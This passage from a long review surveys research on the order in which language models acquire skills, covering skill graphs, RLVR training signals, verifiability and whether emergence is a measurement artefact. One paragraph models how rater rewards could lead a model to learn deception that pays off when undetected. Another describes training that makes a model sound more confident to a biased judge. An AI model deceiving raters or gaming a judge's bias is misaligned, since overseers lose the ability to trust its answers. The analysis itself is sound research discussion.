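A simple pattern can also keep a network from learning a complex one at all. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks still performed perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but fell to about chance when the simple one was. Once they had learned the simple feature, no loss remained to drive them to learn the others. In ordinary text, few simple patterns work every time, so the remaining errors should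 eventually lead a model to learn more complex ones.

### Skills built from other skills

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) represent the relations between skills as a graph. They draw an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. Because only half of the mixture is B data, the A data must help the model learn B at least as much as the B data it replaces.

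One of their tests was a logic puzzle with a chain of letters. For example, r is 1, y is the opposite of r, and b is the opposite of y, so b is 1. Working out the value of the third letter counts as a different skill from working out the first. A model with 125 million parameters needed 35.9% fewer training steps to learn the third skill when it trained on a balanced mixture of the first three than on the third alone. The effect also appeared in a more natural task, writing questions in Spanish. Mixing in English question writing and some question answering in both languages lowered the loss by 4.1%, although the model saw only a quarter as much of the Spanish question-writing data.

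An arrow from A to B in this graph doesn't mean that B is impossible without A. In three-digit addition, the model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, even though calculating the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. Someone drawing the graph from the rules of arithmetic would instead have drawn the arrow from the ones to the tens, because of carrying.

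The graph also depends on how researchers divide up the data. When Chen and colleagues divided one set of instructions by type, they found 97.4% of the possible arrows, meaning that nearly every type helped every other. They found only 3.9% in legal texts divided by source, where almost no source helped another. Neither graph gives a useful order. The Spanish example came from a third collection, divided by task category, which had 42.7%.

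That collection, Natural Instructions, also shows why combinations tend to come late even without arrows. Spanish makes up 5% of it, question writing 4%, and question writing in Spanish 0.2%, which is 5% of 4%. If skills combine roughly at random, a combination is far rarer than its parts. Under the quantization model's 1/p rule, question writing in Spanish would take 20 times as long to learn as question writing in general.

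*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that models don't need to be trained on each combination of skills separately. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, about 70 times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining run. A model that can handle even a tenth of these sets must have learned to handle combinations that weren't in its training data.

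Arora and Goyal's theory starts from the scaling laws instead of modeling the training process. These laws are formulas, fitted to measurements, for how loss falls as parameters and data increase. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a text can often continue in several ways. In the formula they use, the avoidable part roughly halves when parameters and data both grow tenfold. They assume that each passage requires k randomly chosen skills, and they test understanding with multiple-choice questions about the passage. Competence at a skill is the share of correct answers on passages that require it. They also assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the avoidable loss.

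The main step is to join passages in pairs. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of single passages, and a pair fails when either half does, up to 20% of pairs fail. If a tenfold increase in scale cuts the error rate on single passages to 5%, at most 10% of pairs fail, which was the smaller model's rate on single passages. If each passage requires k random skills, a joined pair requires 2k, which can be regrouped as k random pairs of skills. The theory's guarantee for single skills in the smaller model therefore holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to sets of four.

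Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that most of the mistakes cannot fall on just a few skills, because passages that mix skills at random spread any set of mistakes widely. They also conclude that models become competent at frequent skills sooner than at rare ones, as in the quantization model.

The two papers differ on whether combinations of skills have to lag behind single skills. Chen and colleagues hold that models learn skills in a natural order, and that advanced skills take less data when the model also trains on their prerequisites. Arora and Goyal conclude that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Their theory still allows pairs of skills to lag by as much as a tenfold increase in both parameters and data, which takes roughly a hundred times the computation, but a real model could be good at pairs much sooner.

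Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper measures. Arora and Goyal never test a skill alone. A mistake on a passage counts against every skill the passage needs, so their score for a single skill already includes the difficulty of using it alongside others. This makes it less surprising that scores for pairs of skills keep up with scores for single skills. In the letter puzzles, each answer depends on the one before, and a model that gets each step right 90% of the time gets five in a row right only 59% of the time if its errors are independent. Combinations of this kind should lag behind their individual steps, but there is much less reason to expect a lag when a passage merely happens to need several skills at the same time. Neither paper proves that a model must learn the parts first, since it could memorise common combinations whole.

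### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly complain that "simple" often means whatever the network learned first. Zhang and colleagues count units, Saxe and colleagues measure correlations, and others look at how many neighbouring words a prediction uses. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes further approaches, including one based on which functions a network would compute if its weights were picked at random. These measures may disagree, and none of them ranks tasks such as writing a persuasive letter or debugging a program. Liu and colleagues note that such measures apply to mathematical functions and can't be used to rate the complexity of tasks.

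Each of the theorists' measures is, however, precise within its own setting, and its predictions can be proved wrong there. Zhang and colleagues' theory implied that making the patterns equally strong would remove the later plateaus in one type of network but not in another, and their simulations matched. This answers the charge of circularity for small networks, but it gives no way to rank a chatbot's skills in advance. *Position* raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur often, and that the patterns common in nature or in collected data also happen to be simple. If so, simplicity would explain little that frequency doesn't already explain.

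A more specific weakness of the quantization model is that it treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a graph of dependencies might be more realistic. The assumption may distort the predicted order less than it seems to. If skill B can't work without skill A, every use of B is also a use of A, so A is at least as frequent as B and comes no later in the ranking. This argument fails if A appears in the text mostly as part of B, because learning A may then not lower the loss until the language model has learned the rest of B.

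Michaud and colleagues also assume that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, or quanta, which they consider their riskiest assumption. They found that on most tokens the loss improves at several model sizes rather than in one jump. They can explain this by saying that predicting such a token draws on many quanta, each learned at a different point. But almost any curve fits a theory that attributes sudden improvement to one quantum and gradual improvement to many. They concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

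Finally, most of the proofs concern networks far smaller and simpler than a language model. Zhang and colleagues could analyse the course of learning only for networks with two layers. Large random starting weights generally remove the stages, and some common types of neuron probably don't produce them at all. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves results about how networks with many layers leave the first saddle, but only suggests that they then visit a series of others. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines how simplicity bias differs between training algorithms. Because of these differences, a developer might alter the order without changing the data.

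Supporters can point out that Zhang and colleagues' results on resting points also cover deep networks, and that many of the deep networks they simulated did learn in stages. Arora and Goyal avoid the problem by starting from scaling laws measured on real language models, but they can't predict how fast the loss will fall within a particular field such as mathematics or finance, and so can't predict which field's skills will come first. Supporters can reply more directly by measuring the order in real models, as Liu and colleagues did with their 91 small tasks. They found that composite tasks mostly emerged after their components.

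## The view that the training reward fixes the order

Liu and colleagues measured the order in which abilities emerge during pretraining. Developers control what a model practises much more directly in post-training, and many practitioners think this now determines which abilities improve first. They expect a model to get good first at whatever training can reward easily, often and unambiguously. An older version of the argument is that the pretraining loss itself predicts which abilities will emerge.

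### What a lower loss predicts

Jacob Steinhardt, who made the 2030 forecasts, has also proposed two principles for guessing which abilities will appear next. The first is that a capability that would help lower a model's training loss will probably emerge in future models, even if current ones show little of it. Loss falls predictably as models and datasets grow, and gaining useful abilities that models still lack could produce the next reduction. Steinhardt finds that this principle fits several past cases. Arithmetic helps a model predict text that contains sums. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, helps because recognising the task makes later tokens easier to predict.

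The first principle is a less clear fit for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Steinhardt applies his second principle here, that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models get larger and train on more and better data. Small models did worse when they reasoned in steps than when they answered directly, and only very large models benefited. Suppose a model answers a five-step problem directly with 40% accuracy. If it gets each written step right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. Reasoning in steps becomes more accurate than answering directly once accuracy per step passes about 83%, so smooth improvement on single steps can still change which method works better.

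Steinhardt applies the same reasoning to rewards from human raters. In his example, a good honest answer scores 6 out of 7, while a deceptive answer scores 6.5 if the rater misses the deception and 1 if the rater catches it. Deception scores higher than honesty on average only if it succeeds more than about 91% of the time (5 divided by 5.5). A model trained on such scores would show little blatant deception until it was already very good at it. The success rate varies between questions, so the change would be less abrupt than a single threshold implies, but the model would still become capable of deception well before it showed much of it.

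Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to a common argument in which people describe one algorithm in English, think of another that would achieve a lower loss, and conclude that training will favour the second. He argues that training adjusts the parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest from their current values, which may not lead to the better algorithm. His best evidence is distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. The distilled network reaches a substantially lower loss than a network of the same capacity that trains normally until it stops improving. This shows that a network of that capacity can implement a better solution than the one ordinary training found.

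Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that training selects for a combination of low loss and inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others. Researchers can then hold one fixed and study the other's effect on which solutions are selected. Turner said no one knows that training selects on that combination in the way the argument needs.

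Turner's objection weakens confident forecasts more than it weakens Steinhardt's principle, which only identifies likely candidates. Steinhardt acknowledges that the loss might level off first, or that other abilities might lower it instead. But his supporting cases are all abilities that did appear, and a fair test would also count those that would have lowered the loss but never appeared. The principle is also little help in predicting order, since almost any skill would lower the loss a little. Turner's point is easier to quantify in reinforcement learning, because a model can learn only from solutions it produces.

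### When a group of attempts teaches anything

Common forms of RLVR compare a group of G attempts at the same problem and learn nothing if all of them get the same reward. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is therefore

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

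*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives an equivalent form, pass@G minus the chance that all G attempts succeed. The table shows the results for groups of eight and the average number of attempts a model must make to get one mixed group.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a mixed group | Attempts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 20% | 83% | 9.6 |
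| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of groups provide no training signal, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) also calculates. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold success rate below which most groups provide no signal, about 8% for groups of eight. It reports that the share of such groups reached 85% at the worst point of training, when the model had effectively stopped learning.

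When p is very small, the model needs about 1/p attempts per mixed group, whatever the group size. The chance of a mixed group is close to G × p, so doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the number of attempts. The quantization model has a similar rule for pretraining, but there p is how often predicting the text requires a skill, while here it is how often the model already succeeds. That success rate changes as the model learns. A skill that starts at 20% gets about a hundred times as many mixed groups as one that starts at 0.1%, and still more as it improves towards 50%, so it can be close to mastery before the other has noticeably improved.

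A rare success still produces a strong update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) analyses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that divides each attempt's advantage over the group average by the spread of the group's rewards. If k of the G attempts succeed, the strength of the update is √(k(G − k))/G. With eight attempts, this is 0.33 for a single success, two-thirds of the maximum of 0.5 reached with four. Models improve slowly on hard problems mainly because few groups contain both successes and failures, and much less because the updates from those groups are weak.

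Developers have ways around this. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes DAPO, which detects groups with identical rewards and samples again. This keeps useless groups out of the updates, but at a success rate of 0.1% the model still needs about a thousand attempts to find a mixed group. Another method gives groups with identical rewards a signal based on how uncertain the model was about each token. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed, as the Olmo 3 team tried, also helps, because a program that passes seven tests out of ten gets a higher reward than one that passes two.

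*EP-GRPO* also cites a finding that the share of groups without a signal varies drastically between tasks when a model trains on several at once. A method that shifted effort between the tasks substantially improved the worst-performing one. Such a method can therefore change the order that starting success rates would otherwise produce.

### Checking cost, delay and noise

All of this assumes that a person or program can tell success from failure. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, explains that if people have to grade every attempt, the cost of paying them and the speed at which they work limit how much a model can practise. Harder tasks also need specialists, who are scarcer. If a program does the grading, the main limit is computing power.

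Suppose an expert charges $50 to grade an answer. A budget of $1 million buys 20,000 graded attempts, or 2,500 groups of eight. At a success rate of 20%, about 2,080 groups would be mixed, meaning they contain both right and wrong answers. At 0.1%, only about 20 would be. A program that checks an answer for a tenth of a cent could grade a billion attempts for the same money, enough for about a million mixed groups even at the 0.1% success rate. Cheap checking can therefore make up for a low success rate within limits, though producing the attempts would then cost much more than checking them.

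Delay is a separate obstacle, because each round of attempts should come from the model updated by the previous round. If a result takes a week, a developer can run only 52 rounds a year, however many attempts run in parallel. With a one-minute check, a developer can run more than a thousand rounds a day, if the rest of the training can keep up.

Graders also make mistakes. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) works out how random errors by an AI judge affect group comparisons. Let S be the variance of true quality within a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. For an attempt whose quality is one standard deviation from the group average, the chance that training pushes it in the right direction is

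Φ(√S / √(1 − 1/G)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In groups of eight, this is 86% if quality and error vary equally, and 70% if the errors have four times the variance. These figures are optimistic, because most attempts are closer to the average and easier to misjudge. A noisy judge also rarely gives eight equally bad answers exactly the same score, so a group that should teach nothing pushes the model in a random direction.

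Random errors in a judge's scores tend to cancel out over many attempts, but consistent ones do not. If a judge always prefers legal analysis that sounds confident, more training makes the model sound more confident, whether or not its analysis improves. Toner notes that an AI judge's scores are not guaranteed to track what the developer cares about, and that the only way to find out whether the judge works on a given kind of problem is to try it.

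Cost, delay and noise together give a rough ranking of domains, from easiest to hardest to practise.

| Task | What checks it | Typical wait | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with a known answer | A program | Under a second | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Program with tests | The tests | Seconds to minutes | Faults that the tests don't cover, and poor style |
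| Poem with formal constraints | A program | Under a second | Whether the poem is any good |
| Legal analysis | An expert or an AI judge | Seconds to hours | Errors that the judge shares |
| Folding laundry at home | A person or a camera | Minutes, plus resetting the room | Damage and unusual garments |
| New chemical synthesis | A laboratory experiment | Days or longer | Problems that appear only at larger scale |

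Toner's examples of the poem and the synthesis show why being easy to check matters more than having a definite answer. A proposed synthesis either works or doesn't, but finding out requires an experiment. Many different poems could satisfy the constraints, and a program can check each one instantly.

### Verifiability and uneven progress

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this into a general explanation of why models are so much better at some things than others. He compares AI with the spread of computers in the 1980s, when the best way to predict which jobs computers would take over was to ask whether someone could specify the work as fixed rules, as with bookkeeping. Now, he argues, the best predictor is whether a model can practise the task, which means it can start a new attempt, make a great many of them, and be rewarded automatically for each one. He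 expects models to improve rapidly at such tasks, including mathematics, code and puzzles, and to lag at creative work, strategy and tasks that need common sense and real-world context.

In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy attributes most of that year's progress to RLVR. It improved models so much for the money that laboratories gave it computing power originally meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, while their reinforcement learning runs got much longer. This is a well-placed practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. Toner gives a reason to expect models to surpass people in domains where a program can check answers. Imitating human text trains a model towards human performance, while a checking program keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level. AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, far surpassed the best human players in this way.

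Many of the dates given earlier fit this view. Olympiad mathematics came sooner than forecasters expected, and so did hacking, where a program can often check whether an attack worked. The ability to do laundry still lags. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* observes that people learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is good enough, but current learning methods would have to gather experience in a thousand different homes.

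But verifiability can't explain the early surprises. Levermore judged that models could already write readable Python by February 2023, while Karpathy dates the first RLVR model, OpenAI's o1, to late 2024. The abundance of code in the pretraining text better explains the early skill at Python. Models have since improved rapidly at code and mathematics, but both are plentiful in text as well as easy to check, so this progress doesn't clearly favour the reward view over the data view.

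Tasks that are easy to check but rare in text are a better test of the reward view. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are an example. A program can restart a game at will and check whether the player has won, but text offers little direct practice at unfamiliar interactive games. The best scores rose steeply within about six months, as the reward view would predict, but the scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from practice on similar games.

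If people can check answers automatically, they can also raise a model's score without further training by letting it try many times and keeping the best result. Toner gives the example of o3, another OpenAI model, which scored 88% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles by making 1,024 attempts at each and choosing one by a method OpenAI did not disclose. Part of the lead in checkable domains may therefore come from how people use the models.

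*A Bear Case* raises a different difficulty. It argues that models' abilities vary by specific task rather than by domain, so that a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one, even where any person who could do one could do the other. Karpathy's account can explain some of this, because some tasks within a domain are easier to check than others. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, for example, Karpathy (2026) complains that coding models write programs that work but are bloated, repetitive and awkwardly structured. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program that trains a language model, they couldn't. He suspects that their training has no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one.

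Other failures are harder to explain on this view. Models famously miscounted the letters in "strawberry", although a one-line program can check the answer, so the failure was clearly not due to a lack of checkability.

### What developers choose to train

Karpathy argues that models become good at a task only if it is verifiable and "labs care" about it. Developers build practice environments mainly for skills with economic value, so they build many for code and none for plenty of other skills that a program could check just as well. The summary of his talk, which he had an AI model write, gives a rough formula that multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value, so a capability stays weak if any factor is near zero. The formula can't be exact, if only because it counts economic value twice, since economic value has its effect mostly by attracting training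 attention.

Angry Birds, which researchers wrongly expected AI to master early, fits this amendment. The game is easy to restart and produces a score automatically, but laboratories had little reason to work on it. The amendment also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any weakness can be attributed to a lack of interest from laboratories. To test it, researchers would need to know what a developer trained on before they saw the model's results, and leading developers rarely publish this.

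Chess is a partial exception. Karpathy says that the models got much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he believes this happened because someone at OpenAI decided to add a large amount of chess data to pretraining. He thinks this decision is public information. He also says that some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, reports in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as move sequences, and only games between players rated at least 1800, a strong club level. This confirms that someone deliberately selected chess data. But the appendix doesn't give the number of games or compare the data with GPT-3.5's, so it doesn't establish that the added games caused the improvement. It also reports that larger models in the GPT-4 family solved more chess puzzles without any training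 on puzzles, which suggests that scale mattered too.

The chess games were also pretraining text, and GPT-4 learned from them by predicting the next move. If they caused the improvement, then developers' choices can change the order in which a model acquires capabilities, but this supports the data view at least as much as the reward view.

### Skills that training barely rewards

Toner asks where, outside mathematics and code, developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far gains in graded areas spill over into other skills. Spillover matters to the view that reward fixes the order because skills with little direct reward do improve. Base models can translate and summarise before any reinforcement learning. According to research Toner cites, adding code to the pretraining text improved reasoning on problems unrelated to code. Persuasion may also improve with little direct reward,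 although human raters could reward it indirectly.

Defenders can reply that practice on graded problems teaches habits useful elsewhere. Toner mentions breaking a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and going back to try again. She is less sure how to interpret Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for investigating questions on the web, which was trained by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. It could mean that OpenAI had found a way to grade such tasks at scale, or that earlier practice on mathematics and code let the model learn browsing from far fewer examples.

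Spillover can be limited even within a single game. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also reports how models trained on easy chess puzzles did on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles well above the difficulty they had practised, up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did about as well as before or slightly worse. These models learned from correct answers instead of rewards, so reinforcement learning might produce more spillover, but the result is a reason not to assume that success on easy, checkable problems will carry over to hard ones.

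Developers can also try to extend rewards to more skills. Karpathy thinks that almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests having a panel of AIs judge writing. This approach depends on judging being easier than doing, as it often is for people. Toner, for example, says she is a terrible designer but can tell a good logo from an amateur one. Users of AI agents could also supply a reward by marking whether each task succeeded, but an agent has to be useful before it can attract enough users to provide that data.

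The reward view can't explain a model's first successes without the data view, because how often the model succeeds at the start of reinforcement learning depends largely on pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning then adds abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

Before most of the recent progress, Toner guessed that developers would find ways to grade some more domains automatically, but that these would cover only a small share of what people want from AI. She expected training on them to generalise well enough that models could perform excellently in many other areas with hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples. She didn't know whether one set of examples could cover a job as broad as personal assistant, or whether booking flights and scheduling meetings would each need their own. If they need separate sets, the order in which models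 learn such tasks will depend partly on which ones developers choose to write examples for.

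## The view that much of the order is chance or measurement

Sceptics doubt the observed order that the data view and the reward view are meant to explain. They argue that changing the scoring rule, the threshold or the random seed of a training run can produce a different order, even with the same text and reward. Much of their case grew out of a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models get larger.

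### The claim of sudden emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In their examples, performance stays near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of word meaning, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

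Wei and colleagues also published a table of such abilities with the scale at which each one appeared. They warned that this scale is not a fixed property of an ability, so the table does not give a reliable order in which abilities emerge. On the same arithmetic test, GPT-3 improved sharply at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA did so only at 68 billion, with about five times as much training computation. The scale also depends on the method. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples in the prompt, while training LaMDA to write out its intermediate steps already helped with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. Because these two entries use different models and different criteria, they don't show that models learn long sums before short ones.

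Wei and colleagues themselves noted that scoring only exact answers could disguise gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

### When every step has to be right

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a single mistake makes the answer wrong, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p^10.

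| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 70% to 90% raises accuracy on the whole task by 32 percentage points. Raising it from 90% to 98% adds another 47. A researcher who grades only final answers would see the model go from rarely completing the task to usually completing it a little later, even though accuracy on each step did not suddenly improve.

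In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built a general argument on this calculation. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of a correct token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting L tokens in a row right is roughly

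exp(−L × (N/c)^α).

To have an even chance of getting a ten-token answer right, a model needs a loss per token ten times lower than for a one-token answer. If the loss halves with every tenfold increase in parameters, reaching that lower loss takes about 2,100 times as many parameters. Two tasks that require the same skill can therefore emerge at model sizes three orders of magnitude apart.

This makes it hard to infer an order of learning from the order in which tasks emerge. At a threshold of 50%, a two-step task "emerges" when accuracy per step reaches 71%, a five-step task at 87% and a ten-step task at 93%. Someone who tested all three would see them emerge in order, even though the model had one skill that slowly became more reliable. Liu and colleagues found that composite tasks mostly emerge after their components, but this could have the same explanation, because a chain of steps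 lags behind its single steps even if the model needs no new skill to combine them. A better test would compare accuracy on the composite with the product of the accuracies on its parts. If a model does each of two steps correctly 90% of the time and the combination 81% of the time, the combination needs no further explanation. If it does the combination correctly only 30% of the time, it probably still lacks something specific to combining the steps.

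Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On the longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped abruptly as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by counting how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. They also used a larger test, because a model with low accuracy can score zero on a small one. For example, a model with 56% accuracy per step completes a ten-step task 0.3% of the time, so it has a 74% chance of getting none right in a test of 100 questions. With enough questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance.

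Schaeffer and colleagues also attributed jumps on classification tasks to scoring. A multiple-choice answer usually counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability, so a small shift in probability can change the score from zero to one. LaMDA's jumps on several such tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which changes smoothly with the probabilities. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under multiple-choice grading or exact matching. That share is weaker evidence if most tasks used those two scores anyway, though BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. They also produced an apparent jump in networks that reconstructed images. The networks' average error improved smoothly, but they seemed to gain the ability abruptly when the researchers counted only images whose error fell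 below a chosen cutoff.

### Two tasks that change places

The threshold can reverse the order of two tasks even if a model eventually does both well. For example, a hypothetical model learns to name a country's capital, which takes one step, and to write a ten-letter word backwards, which takes ten.

| Tokens seen | Capitals correct | Letters correct | Whole words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 40% | 80% | 11% |
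| 200 billion | 55% | 90% | 35% |
| 300 billion | 65% | 96% | 66% |
| 400 billion | 75% | 98% | 82% |
| 500 billion | 85% | 99% | 90% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model acquires capitals at 200 billion tokens and reversed words at 300 billion. Raising the threshold to 80% reverses the order, with reversed words acquired at 400 billion and capitals at 500 billion. At 50% the model is starting to be right more often than wrong, and at 80% it is fairly dependable. Scoring each letter separately would put reversed words first at either threshold. A threshold set relative to each task's best score could change the order again, which matters for interpreting Liu and colleagues' results.

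A test can also measure a skill other than the one it is named for. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law, requires a model both to know the material and to answer in the expected format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes the jumps on MMLU to learning the format. If "knowledge of law" appears to emerge late, that may therefore be when the model learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

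### Repeating the same run

Most studies of scale train one model at each size, because training is expensive. But a run starts from random weights and usually goes through its training text in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when only the seed changes.

Researchers trained small models from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Depending on which seeds the researchers followed from size to size, scores appeared to jump suddenly or improve steadily. The most common score jumped at a particular size, while the share of successful runs rose more gradually. They found a similar split across 250 seeds on a counting task.

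An average can hide differences between training runs. If 100 runs average 60%, every run may score about 60%, or 60 runs may score 100% and 40 may score zero. In the second case, a developer who trains one more model should expect a score of 100% or zero, not 60%. Zhao and colleagues saw both patterns in a test of English grammar with 80 seeds per setting. The models had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule is to move the main verb's "does" to the front, and a plausible wrong rule is to move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

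Chance variation between runs can greatly affect which of two skills seems to come first. Suppose that at a certain model size 70% of runs learn skill A and 40% learn skill B, independently. Then 42% of runs learn only A and 12% learn only B. A researcher can rank the skills at that size only from these runs. In more than one in five of them B would seem to come first, and a researcher with a single run couldn't tell whether it was one of those.

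Chance can even make a skill seem to decline as models grow. When Zhao and colleagues widened the network on the counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

Their evidence from larger language models is less direct. They took copies of two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, randomized the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies all scored about 25% or higher. But the copies shared nearly all their starting weights, and the main difference between the groups was whether they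 produced valid multiple-choice answers. The experiment therefore does not show that full pretraining gives one model knowledge that an otherwise identical model lacks.

The split remained under smooth scoring. On MMLU, the losses also formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). The losses on the training text formed one smooth peak. Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both sides of the older dispute. They argue that some jumps are real differences between models, but that the size at which one run jumps may be a poor guide to the smallest size that can learn the skill. In the addition task, successful runs first appeared with three layers, or with a width of two attention heads, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

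### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents ordinary pretraining as more stable. The study added 45 runs to five existing Pythia runs, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same 300-billion-token text dataset and took 143,000 training steps of about 2 million tokens each.

Across model sizes and seeds, performance on the easier tests began to rise after about 1,000 steps, and most of the learning happened in the first 100,000. The researchers also used statistics of each run's weights to divide it into phases. In the 160-million-parameter models, the second phase change came at about step 18,000 and typically varied by only 800 steps between seeds. The 410-million-parameter models were much less regular. Their first phase change came at about step 18,000 but typically varied by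 22,600 steps, even after the researchers excluded two runs whose loss spiked and accuracy dropped.

Runs with similar accuracy often chose different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs with different seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, two runs would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. The order in which models get a benchmark's individual questions right could therefore vary between runs even if the benchmark's emergence point is stable.

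These results don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues. Van der Wal and colleagues mostly averaged over broad tests, while Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that some runs could barely learn and tested two of them on longer problems than the models had trained on. On four of the eight tests in *PolyPythias*, every model still scored at chance, so those tests couldn't show a split between runs. Ten seeds are also few for detecting a split. If one run in ten never learns a skill, there is still a 35% chance that all ten runs in a study will learn it. Together, the results suggest that the broad course of pretraining is fairly repeatable in small models, and that luck matters most for skills near the limit of what a model can learn.

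### Jumps that smooth scores don't remove

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence were illusions, and later work has found jumps that their explanation doesn't cover. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, and found that accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. If the model was learning the answer format at that point, the change was real but had little to do with the subjects tested.

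The clearest internal example is a copying circuit. After reading A B C A B, a model with this circuit looks back to the first A B and predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes how Olsson and colleagues (2022) tracked the circuit's formation. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a passage from the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. This measure has no pass/fail threshold, yet it changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the circuit formed. A scoring rule also can't explain what happened when the researchers altered the network to make the circuit easier to build: deeper models gained the ability earlier, and one-layer models developed it when they otherwise never did.

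*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several other smooth measures also jump simultaneously in small models, including ones based on vocabulary and word length. But a model can change sharply without any of its parts doing so. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to copy, and their combined effect produced a jump.

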